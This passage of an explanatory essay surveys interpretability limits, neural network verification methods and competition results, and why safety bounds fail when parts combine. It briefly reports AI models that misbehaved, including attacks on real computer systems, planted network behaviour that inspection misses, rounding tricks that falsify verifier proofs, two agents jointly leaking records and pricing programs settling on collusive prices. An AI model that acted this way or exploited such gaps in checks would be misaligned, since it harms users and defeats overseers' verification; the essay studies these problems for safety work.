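The limit depends on more than the number of parameters. ARC got stuck somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters, while Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds for networks with 8,320. Their task was easier to explain because one strong pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention. They also had an easier target. A random sample of 3,000 sequences would typically measure their networks' accuracy to within 0.05 percentage points, while the cubic proof is off by almost 5 points. The proof counts as a success because its bound is guaranteed, but an estimate with that error would fail ARC's test.

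Nobody has shown how to extend compact proofs to large models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them a promising way to judge explanations, but say that getting informative bounds for much larger networks, where superposition adds more noise, is an open problem. The January 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the understanding needed to verify large general systems as "well beyond the current capabilities" of the field.

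People also wrote all the earlier proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this manual work as the main bottleneck and proposes using a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the first one's internal values with a small number of active features at a time. A proof could then refer to these features. For one of its examples, the paper leaves open how to turn the understanding into a formal proof.

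ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. That seems mostly right, but a language model may do the same task in a way that is easier to understand. The 432-parameter network has 16 units, while ARC's handmade version uses 22 for the same task, so training may have had to combine several functions in the same units, which might be unnecessary in a network with more units.

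*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. Its working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had long found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

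If this holds up, it removes one major obstacle, but it doesn't supply the step that AlgZoo lacks. ARC had exact formulas for five units and still couldn't say how often the network would be right, and knowing what most neurons respond to is less precise than having exact formulas.

### Do people need to be able to read the explanation?

One response is that readable explanations are the wrong goal. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability", and regards the hand analysis of AlgZoo mainly as a warm-up. The compounding errors support this position, because thousands of small errors may cancel without any explanation short enough for a person to read, while an algorithm might still keep track of the errors.

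There is little evidence for the alternative so far. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if any method, readable or not, matched sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks. The hand analysis has also produced results that an unreadable estimate wouldn't, such as better networks built from scratch.

Large companies have moved away from full explanation for more practical reasons. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety. Nanda and Chughtai, who both contributed to the paper, had earlier worked on the matrix explanation of the rearrangement networks.

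Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Its main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into readable components. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had also begun research that describes models' cognition at different levels of abstraction.

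Several of Lindsey's reasons have little to do with whether full explanation is possible. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems. Anthropic also needed to investigate cases where its models had misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems. Given those demands, the team might well have changed course even if full explanation had been going better, so its decision is weaker evidence about the limits of explanation than ARC's failure on a 432-parameter network.

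## How bounds are computed and how their cost grows

A program can prove a bound on a network's outputs even if nobody can explain how the network works, because the proof uses only the arithmetic that leads from inputs to outputs. Katz and colleagues, for example, proved limits on the advice the ACAS Xu networks give without working out what any of the 300 units in each network does.

Most verifiers start by quickly calculating a range that must contain the output. If the range is too wide to show whether the specification holds, they do more work to narrow it.

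### Interval propagation

**Interval propagation** goes through a network layer by layer and works out the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Consider a network with the output max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. After ReLU, each unit lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output therefore lies between 0 and 2.

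The upper limit of 2 is correct but too high. The output is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is never more than 1. To reach 2, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ would both have to equal 1. This is impossible because one is the negative of the other, but the ranges don't capture that relationship.

These losses build up with depth. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers a and b with a + b and a − b, and that constants keep every unit active, so ReLU changes nothing. After two layers the numbers are 2a and 2b plus constants, so their true ranges are twice as wide as at the start. Interval propagation doubles the widths at every layer, so its ranges are four times as wide as at the start. After 20 layers, its ranges are about 1,000 times as wide as the true ones.

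### Linear relaxation

**Linear relaxation** bounds each unit with a formula in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. If the value z entering a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the unit's output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the two ends of its graph, and at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example above, z lies between −1 and 1 for both units, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most

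(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the bound equals the true maximum.

Lower bounds from linear relaxation depend on the slope α of the line used to bound max(0, z) from below. Suppose the specification is that max(0, z) − z/2 is never negative when z lies between −1 and 1. This is true, but interval propagation gives a lower bound of only −1/2. Linear relaxation replaces max(0, z) with αz, which gives a lower bound of (α − 1/2)z, whose minimum is −|α − 1/2|. A slope of 0 or 1 does no better than interval propagation. A slope of 1/2 gives a minimum of 0, which proves the specification.

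Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can try any number of them without risking a false proof. A method called CROWN picks slopes by a simple rule, and its successor α-CROWN improves them step by step, much as training improves a network's weights.

A good slope also lets us prove that max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) never exceeds 1 when x lies between 0 and 2, which interval propagation cannot prove. The first unit equals x on this range. With α = 1, the second is at least x − 1, so the output is at most x − (x − 1) = 1.

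### Branch and bound

Sometimes no slope is enough to prove the specification. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 2 in the same network and the specification is that the output is never negative. The upper line for the second unit is now (x + 1)/3, so the output is at least αx − (x + 1)/3. This bound equals −α at x = −1 and 2α − 1 at x = 2. The best choice is α = 1/3, which proves only that the output is at least −1/3.

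Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves it. If x is at most 0, both units output 0. If x is at least 0, the first unit equals x and the upper line for the second improves to x/2, so the output is at least x/2. The output isn't negative in either case.

**Branch and bound** automates this:

1. Bound the output, for example by linear relaxation.
2. If the bound proves the specification, close the case. If the program finds an input that violates it, stop and report the counterexample.
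3. Otherwise, pick a unit that could be active or inactive and create a case for each. (Some programs split the range of an input instead.)
4. Repeat for every case that is still open.

The program has to use the condition that defines each case. In the earlier example, max(0, z) − z/2, the unit is off when z is at most 0, and the output is −z/2, which is never negative. If the program ignored the condition and let z range up to 1, it would get a lower bound of −1/2. The program can apply the condition by shortening z's range if z is an input, but if z is a value deep inside the network, the condition may not correspond to a limit on any single input.

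The β-CROWN method handles this by adding a multiple of the condition to the bound. If β is positive and z is at most 0, then βz is at most 0, so −z/2 is at least −z/2 + βz. Setting β to 1/2 makes the right-hand side zero for every z, which proves the specification for this case. The program searches for a good β as it does for a good slope.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and runs them on graphics processors. It won the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

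Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting 30 units could produce about a billion cases. Real runs are usually much shorter because the verifier settles many cases before splitting every unit, and a unit that is always active or always inactive never needs a split. A specification that covers a wider range of inputs leaves more units that could be either active or inactive, so it tends to take longer to check, even on the same network.

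Two networks with identical outputs can also take different amounts of computation to bound. If z always lies between 1 and 3, then max(0, z) is always active and equals z. But z also equals 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z), which uses two units that can each switch on or off. One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that more of their units can switch, without changing their outputs. The best tool in 2025, α,β-CROWN, solved 78% of that benchmark, and the next best solved 35%.

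### One tree and many trees

A single decision tree is much easier to check. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, defined by the tests on the path to it. To prove a specification, a program goes through the leaves and checks that no box with a forbidden output overlaps the specified inputs. The work grows in proportion to the number of leaves and the length of the paths, so a computer can easily check even a tree with a million leaves.

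Many practical models add up the outputs of several trees, and an input reaches one leaf in each. Adding up the trees' maximums gives a correct but often loose bound, because the highest leaves may exclude each other, as score items can. To find the true maximum, a program has to determine which leaves a single input can reach together. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8^100 combinations of leaves, or about 10^90.

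There is good reason to doubt that any method can always avoid this kind of search. The evidence comes from a problem called 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies every condition in a list like this one:

- A or B or C
- (not A) or B or (not C)
- (not B) or C or D

Making B and C true and A and D false is enough here. With n letters there are 2^n possible choices. Every problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into 3SAT, so a fast method for 3SAT would give a fast method for all of them. "Fast" means that the method runs in polynomial time: its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method. A problem is **NP-hard** if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for 3SAT.

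Checking an ensemble of trees is NP-hard. In the 3SAT problem, the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Each condition can be turned into a tree that tests its three variables and outputs 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. For a list of three conditions, the trees' outputs can add up to 3 exactly when some choice satisfies all three. A program that could always find the maximum of such a total quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

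The difficulty comes entirely from combining these trees, since each one needs only three tests and four leaves, and a person could read it in seconds.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many ensembles can still be verified. *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) reverses the translation, turning ensembles into logical formulas for programs that are good at solving 3SAT and similar problems. The resulting tool checked an ensemble's robustness on 10,500 images of handwritten digits, a task that was too hard for an earlier verifier. In a clinical example, Gisolfi could make an ensemble meet a safety specification by adjusting only the threshold at which it predicts a problem.

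### A network with one hidden layer

Neural networks can encode 3SAT too, even shallow ones. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that deciding whether any allowed input can produce a given kind of output is NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

For the three conditions above, their network has inputs a, b, c and d between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. It adds four terms and subtracts three penalties:

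- For each input x, it adds max(0, x − 1/2) + max(0, 1/2 − x), which is the distance from x to 1/2.
- For "A or B or C", it subtracts max(0, 1 − a − b − c).
- For "(not A) or B or (not C)", it subtracts max(0, 1 − (1 − a) − b − (1 − c)).
- For "(not B) or C or D", it subtracts max(0, 1 − (1 − b) − c − d).

The four distances add up to 2 only if every input is 0 or 1. Each penalty is then 0 if its condition is true and 1 if it is false. So the output can reach 2 if and only if some choice of 0s and 1s satisfies all the conditions. For example, the output is 2 when b and c are 1 and a and d are 0. When a and c are 1 and b and d are 0, the second condition is false and the output is 1.

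With n letters and m conditions, the network needs 2n + m hidden units, and its output can reach n/2 exactly when the conditions have a solution. Proving that the output always stays below n/2 is therefore as hard as proving that no solution exists. This difficulty remains even though every unit in the network has a clear meaning.

Restricting the weights doesn't remove it either. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and constant is zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number. Two values, c and −c, are enough if the specification can combine several variables in one inequality. The problem is also NP-hard when no unit has more than two inputs with non-zero weights. (Katz and colleagues had published an earlier proof of NP-hardness for networks in general. The conclusion was right, but a component that was meant to force inputs close to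 0 or 1 let every value in between through.)

Limiting the number of ReLU units makes bounds easier to compute. A network with at most ten has at most 1,024 patterns of active and inactive units, so checking each pattern by linear programming takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

If a specification is false, Sälzer and Lange's results guarantee a counterexample short enough to write down and check quickly. Nobody knows of a similar guarantee for true specifications, some of which may have only extremely long proofs.

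Hard cases can arise by accident or be built deliberately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a shallow network can contain planted behaviour that inspection misses.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until recently, many computer scientists made a stronger assumption about 3SAT, called the **Exponential Time Hypothesis**. It says that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n letters. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

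The refutation undermines an argument that checking networks with one hidden layer takes exponential time in the number of units, at least in the worst case, though this may still be true. If the hypothesis had been true, some hard 3SAT problems would have had a number of conditions roughly proportional to n. Sälzer and Lange's construction would have turned these problems into networks with a number of units also proportional to n, so checking the networks would have taken exponential time in the number of units.

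NP-hardness is unaffected because it does not rely on the hypothesis. A polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks would still give a polynomial-time method for 3SAT, which would prove that P equals NP, still an open question. A method can also beat exponential time and still be too slow to use. One that took 2^√n steps would need 2^100 steps for an input of 10,000 letters.

A faster method for 3SAT does not automatically make verifiers faster, because writing a network's arithmetic as a list of true-or-false conditions can take far more letters than the network has units. If a network with k units needed k² letters, a method that took 2^√n steps for n letters would still take 2^k steps, no better than trying every pattern of active and inactive units.

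### What verifiers manage in practice

VNN-COMP gives each tool a network, a specification and a time limit. The tool scores points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer. The specifications include:

- An image classifier keeps its answer when the pixels change slightly.
- The estimated remaining life of an aircraft part moves in the expected direction when a sensor reading changes.
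- A learned database index never misses the right position by more than a set amount.
- A controller keeps a simulated system stable.

The competition concentrates on single uses of a network, and Sasaki describes a separate one for networks that control something over many time steps.

In the main track of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. This figure depends heavily on one benchmark with 1,080 problems about tiny networks, all of which it solved. Without that benchmark, its share was 92%. The table shows some of its results from the main track and a second track for benchmarks that fewer teams chose:

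| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

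The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a program can cut the input space into small squares and check each one, but halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs would give 2^3,072 boxes. Some of the specifications for VGG-16 let only one pixel change, which leaves little to check. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both the transformer and the CIFAR-100 problems, also removed many of the easy ones, so you can't tell from the table how much of the difficulty comes from the networks.

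NP-hardness hasn't prevented progress either. One benchmark encoded 100 random 3SAT problems, with up to 100 variables each, as networks with one hidden layer. Three tools solved them all, although 100 variables have about 10^30 possible assignments. Three tools also settled every ACAS Xu problem with a time limit of less than two minutes per problem, whereas Reluplex had needed days in 2017 and left some unfinished.

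The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for four of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
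| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Running without a graphics processor may explain part of the gap, but the pattern also fits the theory, because proving a specification requires covering every input rather than finding one that violates it.

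Vibecheck came second even though AI wrote its code. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. Building a strong verifier has evidently become much easier, but Vibecheck still uses the same underlying methods as its competitors, including linear relaxation and branch and bound.

One team trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make them provably robust, then gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 specifications. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of them. Widening one network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%, but widening a similar network, trained to withstand larger changes to the pixels, made almost no difference. Computing time therefore depends on the training method and the property to be proved, as well as on the network's size.

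Most of the image specifications cover only small changes to one image, so a proof for one image gives no guarantee about another. Proofs that cover every state of a system exist mainly for small networks with few inputs. One benchmark requires safety proofs over the whole range of states of simple control systems, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

The language problems are also limited in scope. The sentence classifiers in the first table are meant for tasks such as recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box of such numbers around different wordings of a sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model or new wordings that fall outside the box.

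### When the computer rounds

These methods usually treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds numbers. Suppose someone adds the term 100 × (1 − t) to a network's output, where t = 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In exact arithmetic t is 1, so the term is zero and a proof that the output never exceeds 5 remains valid. But a computer evaluating t from left to right normally loses the 1 to rounding, so t is 0 and the output is 100 too high. Szász and colleagues exploited this kind of difference.

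One defence is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If the verifier works from left to right, 2^53 + 1 becomes a range from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2. Then t lies between 0 and 2, and the verifier can no longer prove the false bound. But a verifier that calculates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 instead gets exactly 1 and misses the problem. Outward rounding protects against rounding errors that arise in the verifier's own order of operations, but the deployed program may use a different order. The developers of PyRAT, one of the stronger tools in both competitions, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

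Another defence is to leave a margin for rounding error. If an engineer can show that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.001, a proof that the exact output stays below 4.999 guarantees that the deployed output stays below 5. The engineer has to prove that limit for the actual program and hardware, or the margin is a guess. A single decision tree mostly avoids the issue because it compares stored numbers instead of adding them.

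Ordinary rounding errors are tiny, but they can change the result in close cases. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. They published two sets of scores, one that required a counterexample to work exactly on their machine and one that allowed it to miss by up to 10^−6.

The choice of rule made a large difference on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. A tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. NNV came first under the exact rule, but under the other rule the organisers counted 19 of its proofs as wrong and its score fell to zero. Rounding may not be the only reason for the disagreement, since one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

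For 2026, the organisers fixed the software version that decides whether a counterexample works. A tool still earns full points if its counterexample misses by up to 10^−4, but such a near miss can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise. It makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't show how the network will behave on a different computer.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In another 2025 benchmark, the designers hid a counterexample in each of the 50 problems, yet CORA wrongly reported proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12. The organisers eventually want every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them. Such checks would catch many mistakes in the verifier, but they would catch a rounding problem only if the checker followed the deployed program's arithmetic.

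## Whether bounds survive when simple parts are connected or run in a loop

Most VNN-COMP proofs cover a single use of a single network. Real systems usually have several parts, and many run in a **closed loop**, meaning their outputs change their later inputs. A bound on each part doesn't automatically give a bound on the whole system.

Some AI safety researchers use an ordinary computer to show that understanding each part of a system doesn't reveal what the whole is doing. A good engineer can understand how a transistor works, how transistors make up a processor, how a compiler turns Python into instructions for that processor, and how a Python program trains a neural network. The engineer still doesn't know what the trained network is doing. Inspecting every logic gate while a program stole passwords wouldn't reveal the theft either, because each gate would be working correctly.

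Others reply that engineers can combine readable parts into a readable whole, and already do so in very complicated systems. On this view, how the parts connect matters most, because people can combine many more of them when each can affect the others in only a few ways. Sceptics answer that we understand such systems well enough to use them but not well enough to guarantee much about them.

The computer example is a little unfair, since nobody chose the network's weights and the engineer never knew what they meant. But it does show that readable parts don't always make a readable whole. Both sides agree that the central problem is getting from understanding the parts to understanding the whole, and Cognitive Emulation lacked that step.

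### Two safe agents and an unsafe pair

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a version of this for AI agents. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, that having both u₁ and u₂ makes f possible. Suppose u₁ is reading customer records, u₂ is sending email outside the company, and f is leaking the records. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't leak the records, but two agents with one capability each can do it by working together.

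Spera calls the example "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that logicians and security experts have long known about the effect. The effect depends on a rule that needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, the pair could reach only what one or the other agent could reach alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough.

The theorem establishes that checking whether each agent could do harm alone is not enough to approve a group of agents. Spera's further claim that separate checks give no formal guarantee "regardless of how carefully those components are designed" is too strong, because a stricter check on each agent would have worked. If the company approved only agents that lack u₁, no group of approved agents could leak the records.

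Checking the whole group of agents is also easy once someone has written down the rules, though getting a complete list of rules is probably harder. Spera's algorithm starts with everything the agents can do between them and applies the rules until nothing new appears, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the list.

To see how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Nothing suggests that these combinations were dangerous. Some of the paper's other results are wrong as stated. One theorem implies that two capabilities together can never add more than the sum of what each adds alone, but in the example above, u₁ and u₂ each add one capability alone and three together. A lemma behind the paper's proposed audit method fails on the same example.

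### The $23 million book

In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. As Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains, two sellers were setting their prices by formula:

- Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's.
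- A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

Both rules make some sense. The first slightly undercuts a rival's price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook, which used the second, didn't have the book and would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin.

Together, the rules multiply both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each round. A book that starts at $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed and profnath cut its price back to $106.23.

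Under their separate rules, the first seller never charges more than its rival, and the second never charges more than 1.28 times its rival's price. Both bounds held as prices rose to $23 million, but neither capped the price in dollars because each depends on the other seller's price, which was also rising.

However, the pair's behaviour was not hard to predict. Applying the two rules in turn, starting from the $1,730,045.91 that Eisen first saw, gives about $3,536,674 after the fifth price change, compared with the $3,536,675.57 he saw. Anyone who had both formulas could have found the problem with one multiplication, but each seller presumably knew only its own.

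### Programs that learn from each other

The booksellers' formulas stayed fixed, but when the parts learn from each other, even someone who knows both rules may not be able to predict the result.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by doing more of whatever works. If xᵢ is how often the first player chooses move i, it changes at the rate

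xᵢ × (average payoff of move i − the player's average payoff over all moves).

The second player follows the same rule. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a tie is worth nothing, the simulated play cycled in regular patterns. Sato and colleagues then made a tie worth 0.5 to the first player and −0.5 to the second. When the first player began with 50% rock, 1% paper and 49% scissors, play became chaotic, and small forecast errors grew about tenfold every 37 units of time. When the first player began with 50% rock, 5% paper and 45% scissors, errors hardly grew. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce.

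Each player's average payoff over time is still guaranteed to equal what they would get if both chose each move a third of the time, which is the game's equilibrium. The logistic map's long-run averages were similarly easy to estimate. This guarantee depends on the learning rule and the game. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes learners who adjust in fixed-size steps while sharing common resources. They also behave chaotically, but their average results are worse than at equilibrium.

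*Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that the same kind of learning rule can imitate essentially any smooth system of equations, to any accuracy and for any length of time, given the right table of payoffs. One example in the paper is a table with 11 rows and 11 columns that reproduces the Lorenz system, the three equations behind the phrase "butterfly effect".

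The learners in that game also have what is called a no-regret guarantee, which means that in the long run their average payoff is at least as good as that of the best single choice they could have stuck to. They achieve this while their choices from day to day never settle down. A proven bound on average performance can therefore say almost nothing about what a system will do tomorrow. (*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) goes further still, which makes some questions about such learners undecidable, as they are for saturated linear maps.)

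Andrade and colleagues chose their payoffs to produce the behaviour they wanted, so we can't infer from the theorem how often it happens by accident. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied games with random payoffs and many possible moves in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. They found that the range of conditions under which learning settles down shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows, and they suggest that chaos may be the norm in complicated games.

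### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Learning programs can also settle down somewhere that nobody intended. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program could charge one of 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each seller had charged. It kept a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices and a column for each price it could charge next, or 3,375 cells in all. Each cell held an estimate of long-run profit. After every round the program updated one cell by a rule called Q-learning:

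new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the new row)

Here α sets the speed of learning and δ sets the weight of future profits. In the main experiments, δ was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, and did so less often over time.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. Once the programs had settled, their profits were on average 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the level of a perfect cartel. The programs didn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the two sellers ended up with the same constant price in 28% of sessions and with different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled.

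No theorem guarantees that two such programs will settle, and Calvano and colleagues thought a mathematical analysis was out of reach, so they ran simulations. But some bounds follow from the programs' structure. Neither program can charge more than the highest of its 15 prices, which was slightly above the cartel price. Once learning stops, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 pairs, so the prices must start repeating within 225 rounds. Anyone who has the two finished tables can therefore work out all future prices, but it is hard to predict which tables the learning will produce.

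It is hard to say why prices stay high, even with the finished tables. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish each other. If one cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced both the high prices and this pattern. But testing the programs with learning switched off, they found that the punishment would deter only price cuts that no sensible seller would make. In their view, prices stay high because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable.

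*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that much simpler programs, which estimate demand from past sales and then pick the best price, can end up charging above the competitive level without any threat of punishment. Prices also depend on the information each program receives. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a simplified market in which learners reach competitive prices if they find out what every possible price would have earned, but settle on higher prices if they see only the result of the price they chose.

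Some evidence comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that looked at areas where two firms competed. Margins rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. An auditor who tested either firm's software alone could easily have missed the effect.

### Proving what a controlled machine will do

When a network steers a machine, the loop includes the physical world. The network reads the machine's state and sends a command, the machine moves, and the network reads the new state. To prove that nothing goes wrong, a verifier starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every command the network could send. It then calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from there.

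Each of these sets is an over-approximation, and the excess carries over into the next step. If every step makes the set 5% too wide, the set will be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps (1.05^100).

A method that ignores how variables are related can give far looser bounds. Suppose a controller reads a position x between −1 and 1 and moves the machine by −x/2. The new position is x/2, so the machine gets closer to zero at every step. But interval propagation treats the position and the command as unrelated, so it adds the range −1 to 1 to the range −0.5 to 0.5 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true position is within 0.001 of zero, while the calculated range extends to about 58 on either side.

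Better tools track how each later state depends on the starting state. They may also split the starting set into small pieces and follow each one separately.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four such tools did on 12 control problems. The networks had at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Some of the results were:

| System | Property to prove | Result |
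| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | Keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front slows | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
| Four-rotor drone | Settles near its target height within 5 seconds | CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 3,466; JuliaReach couldn't prove it |
| Pole on a cart | Stays almost exactly upright from 8 to 10 seconds after the start | CORA proved it, but only for starting ranges 40% as wide |
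| Docking spacecraft | Obeys a speed limit for 40 seconds | No tool proved it for the full starting range |

The problems were the same as in 2025 and the answers had barely changed, although some tools had become faster. In the docking problem, simulated flights look fine, but the set of reachable states that CORA calculates "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues mostly attribute this to the speed limit, which varies with the distance to the target in a way that these tools handle poorly. JuliaReach managed a proof after halving the range of starting speeds, so the failure reflects the limits of the tools more than a flaw in the controller.

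Training can make a controller easier to verify. In one problem, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to check whether a small robot with an ordinarily trained controller would avoid an obstacle and reach its goal. The same check took 2 seconds for a controller trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

The ACAS Xu proofs covered a network's advice but not the aircraft's movements. Another problem includes both. Nine small networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is descending, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. Assuming the pilot always responds with the middle of the allowed accelerations, three tools proved the aircraft safe for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. When the pilot responded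 in the least helpful way allowed, 22.5 was no longer safe either. The networks were the same in both cases, so analysing them alone could not have shown whether the aircraft was safe at 22.5 feet per second.

Small details of the loop can matter just as much. In a pendulum problem, three tools proved that the controller works, but a fourth, immrax, found a violation. Immrax was analysing a slightly different system. The other three assumed that the network sends a new command every 0.05 seconds, as the problem states, while immrax can handle only a network that responds continuously.

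### What restores a bound on the whole

One remedy is to give each part a **contract**, which states what the part guarantees as long as its inputs meet certain conditions. If the guarantees together ensure that every part's conditions hold, the whole system is bounded, without anyone having to analyse all the parts at once.

Each bookseller's contract could be "If the other seller's price is at most $200, mine will be at most $200." The first seller already keeps it, because 0.9983 × 200 is $199.66. The second doesn't, because 1.270589 × 200 is about $254, but it could by charging the lower of $200 and 1.270589 times its rival's price. If both sellers keep the contract and both prices start at or below $200, the first price change leaves them within the limit, and so does every later one.

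A **barrier certificate** expresses the same argument as a function B of the system's state. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative in every allowed starting state.
2. B is positive in every unsafe state.
3. No step leads from a state where B is zero or negative to one where it is positive.

The system can then never reach an unsafe state. For the booksellers with the $200 cap, B can be the higher price minus 200.

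A **Lyapunov certificate** is a function that proves a system approaches a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For some systems, the proof also needs a minimum rate of decrease. For the controller that moves a machine by −x/2, the distance from zero is such a function because it halves at each step.

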